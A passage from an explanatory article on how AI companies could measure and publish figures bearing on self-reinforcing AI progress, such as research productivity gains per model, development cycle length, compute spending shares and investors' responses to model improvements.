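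The analysis worked because the ratio moved far from one in both directions, and because doctors knew when patients fell ill and roughly how long the virus takes to pass from one person to the next. AI companies could collect similar information by grouping projects, including failed ones, by start date and recording what each group led to. The same lag would matter even more for AI. If it is three years, spending could keep rising for years after new projects had stopped replacing themselves, because current construction reflects investors' earlier decisions.

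Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and publish without revealing much. One of the most valuable is the gain in research productivity from each new model. Survey estimates vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to measure the gain with a randomised trial.

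Such a trial could be quite small. Suppose a laboratory randomly assigns research tasks to two models four index points apart, and the logarithm of output per task has a standard deviation of 0.5. The laboratory would need about 44 tasks with each model to distinguish a gain of 15 per cent per point, the threshold in their rough calibration, from their estimate of 9 per cent. With models only one point apart, it would need about 700. Either trial would be far quicker than waiting a century for yearly totals. But finishing tasks faster is only part of research progress, so the laboratory would also have to track which results survived evaluation and reached the next model. Burtsev asks for this surviving fraction too, and thinks a change in how effectively each improvement produces the next might be detectable before the most visible acceleration.

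The length of the development cycle is easier to record, and many estimates depend on it. Sornette finds that the growth rate of a temporary surge is enough to show whether the branching ratio is above one, provided the surge did not come from outside, but that the size of the ratio depends on the delay. For AI, researchers would need to measure separately how long a better model takes to improve its successor and how long a dollar takes to return as new investment.

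Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The share spent on running AI researchers is missing from the spending-based estimate of the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues did find an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. They suggest an easy way to find out whether chips limit research, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

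The equivalent for the investment loop is the share of spending that earlier AI investment caused. This share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it gives m only when multiplied by the factor by which investment grows over one generation. Company accounts can separate AI revenue from advertising revenue, but they do not record what investors would otherwise have done with their money.

Investors' response is the hardest figure to obtain. Cunningham and colleagues ask for credible estimates of how AI companies' financing costs change when their models improve. Share prices on the day of a release are a poor substitute, because they already reflect investors' expectations and move only if the model is better or worse than expected. Comparing loan terms and funding rounds before and after unexpected test results would be more informative, especially if researchers also checked whether the company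 then spent the money.
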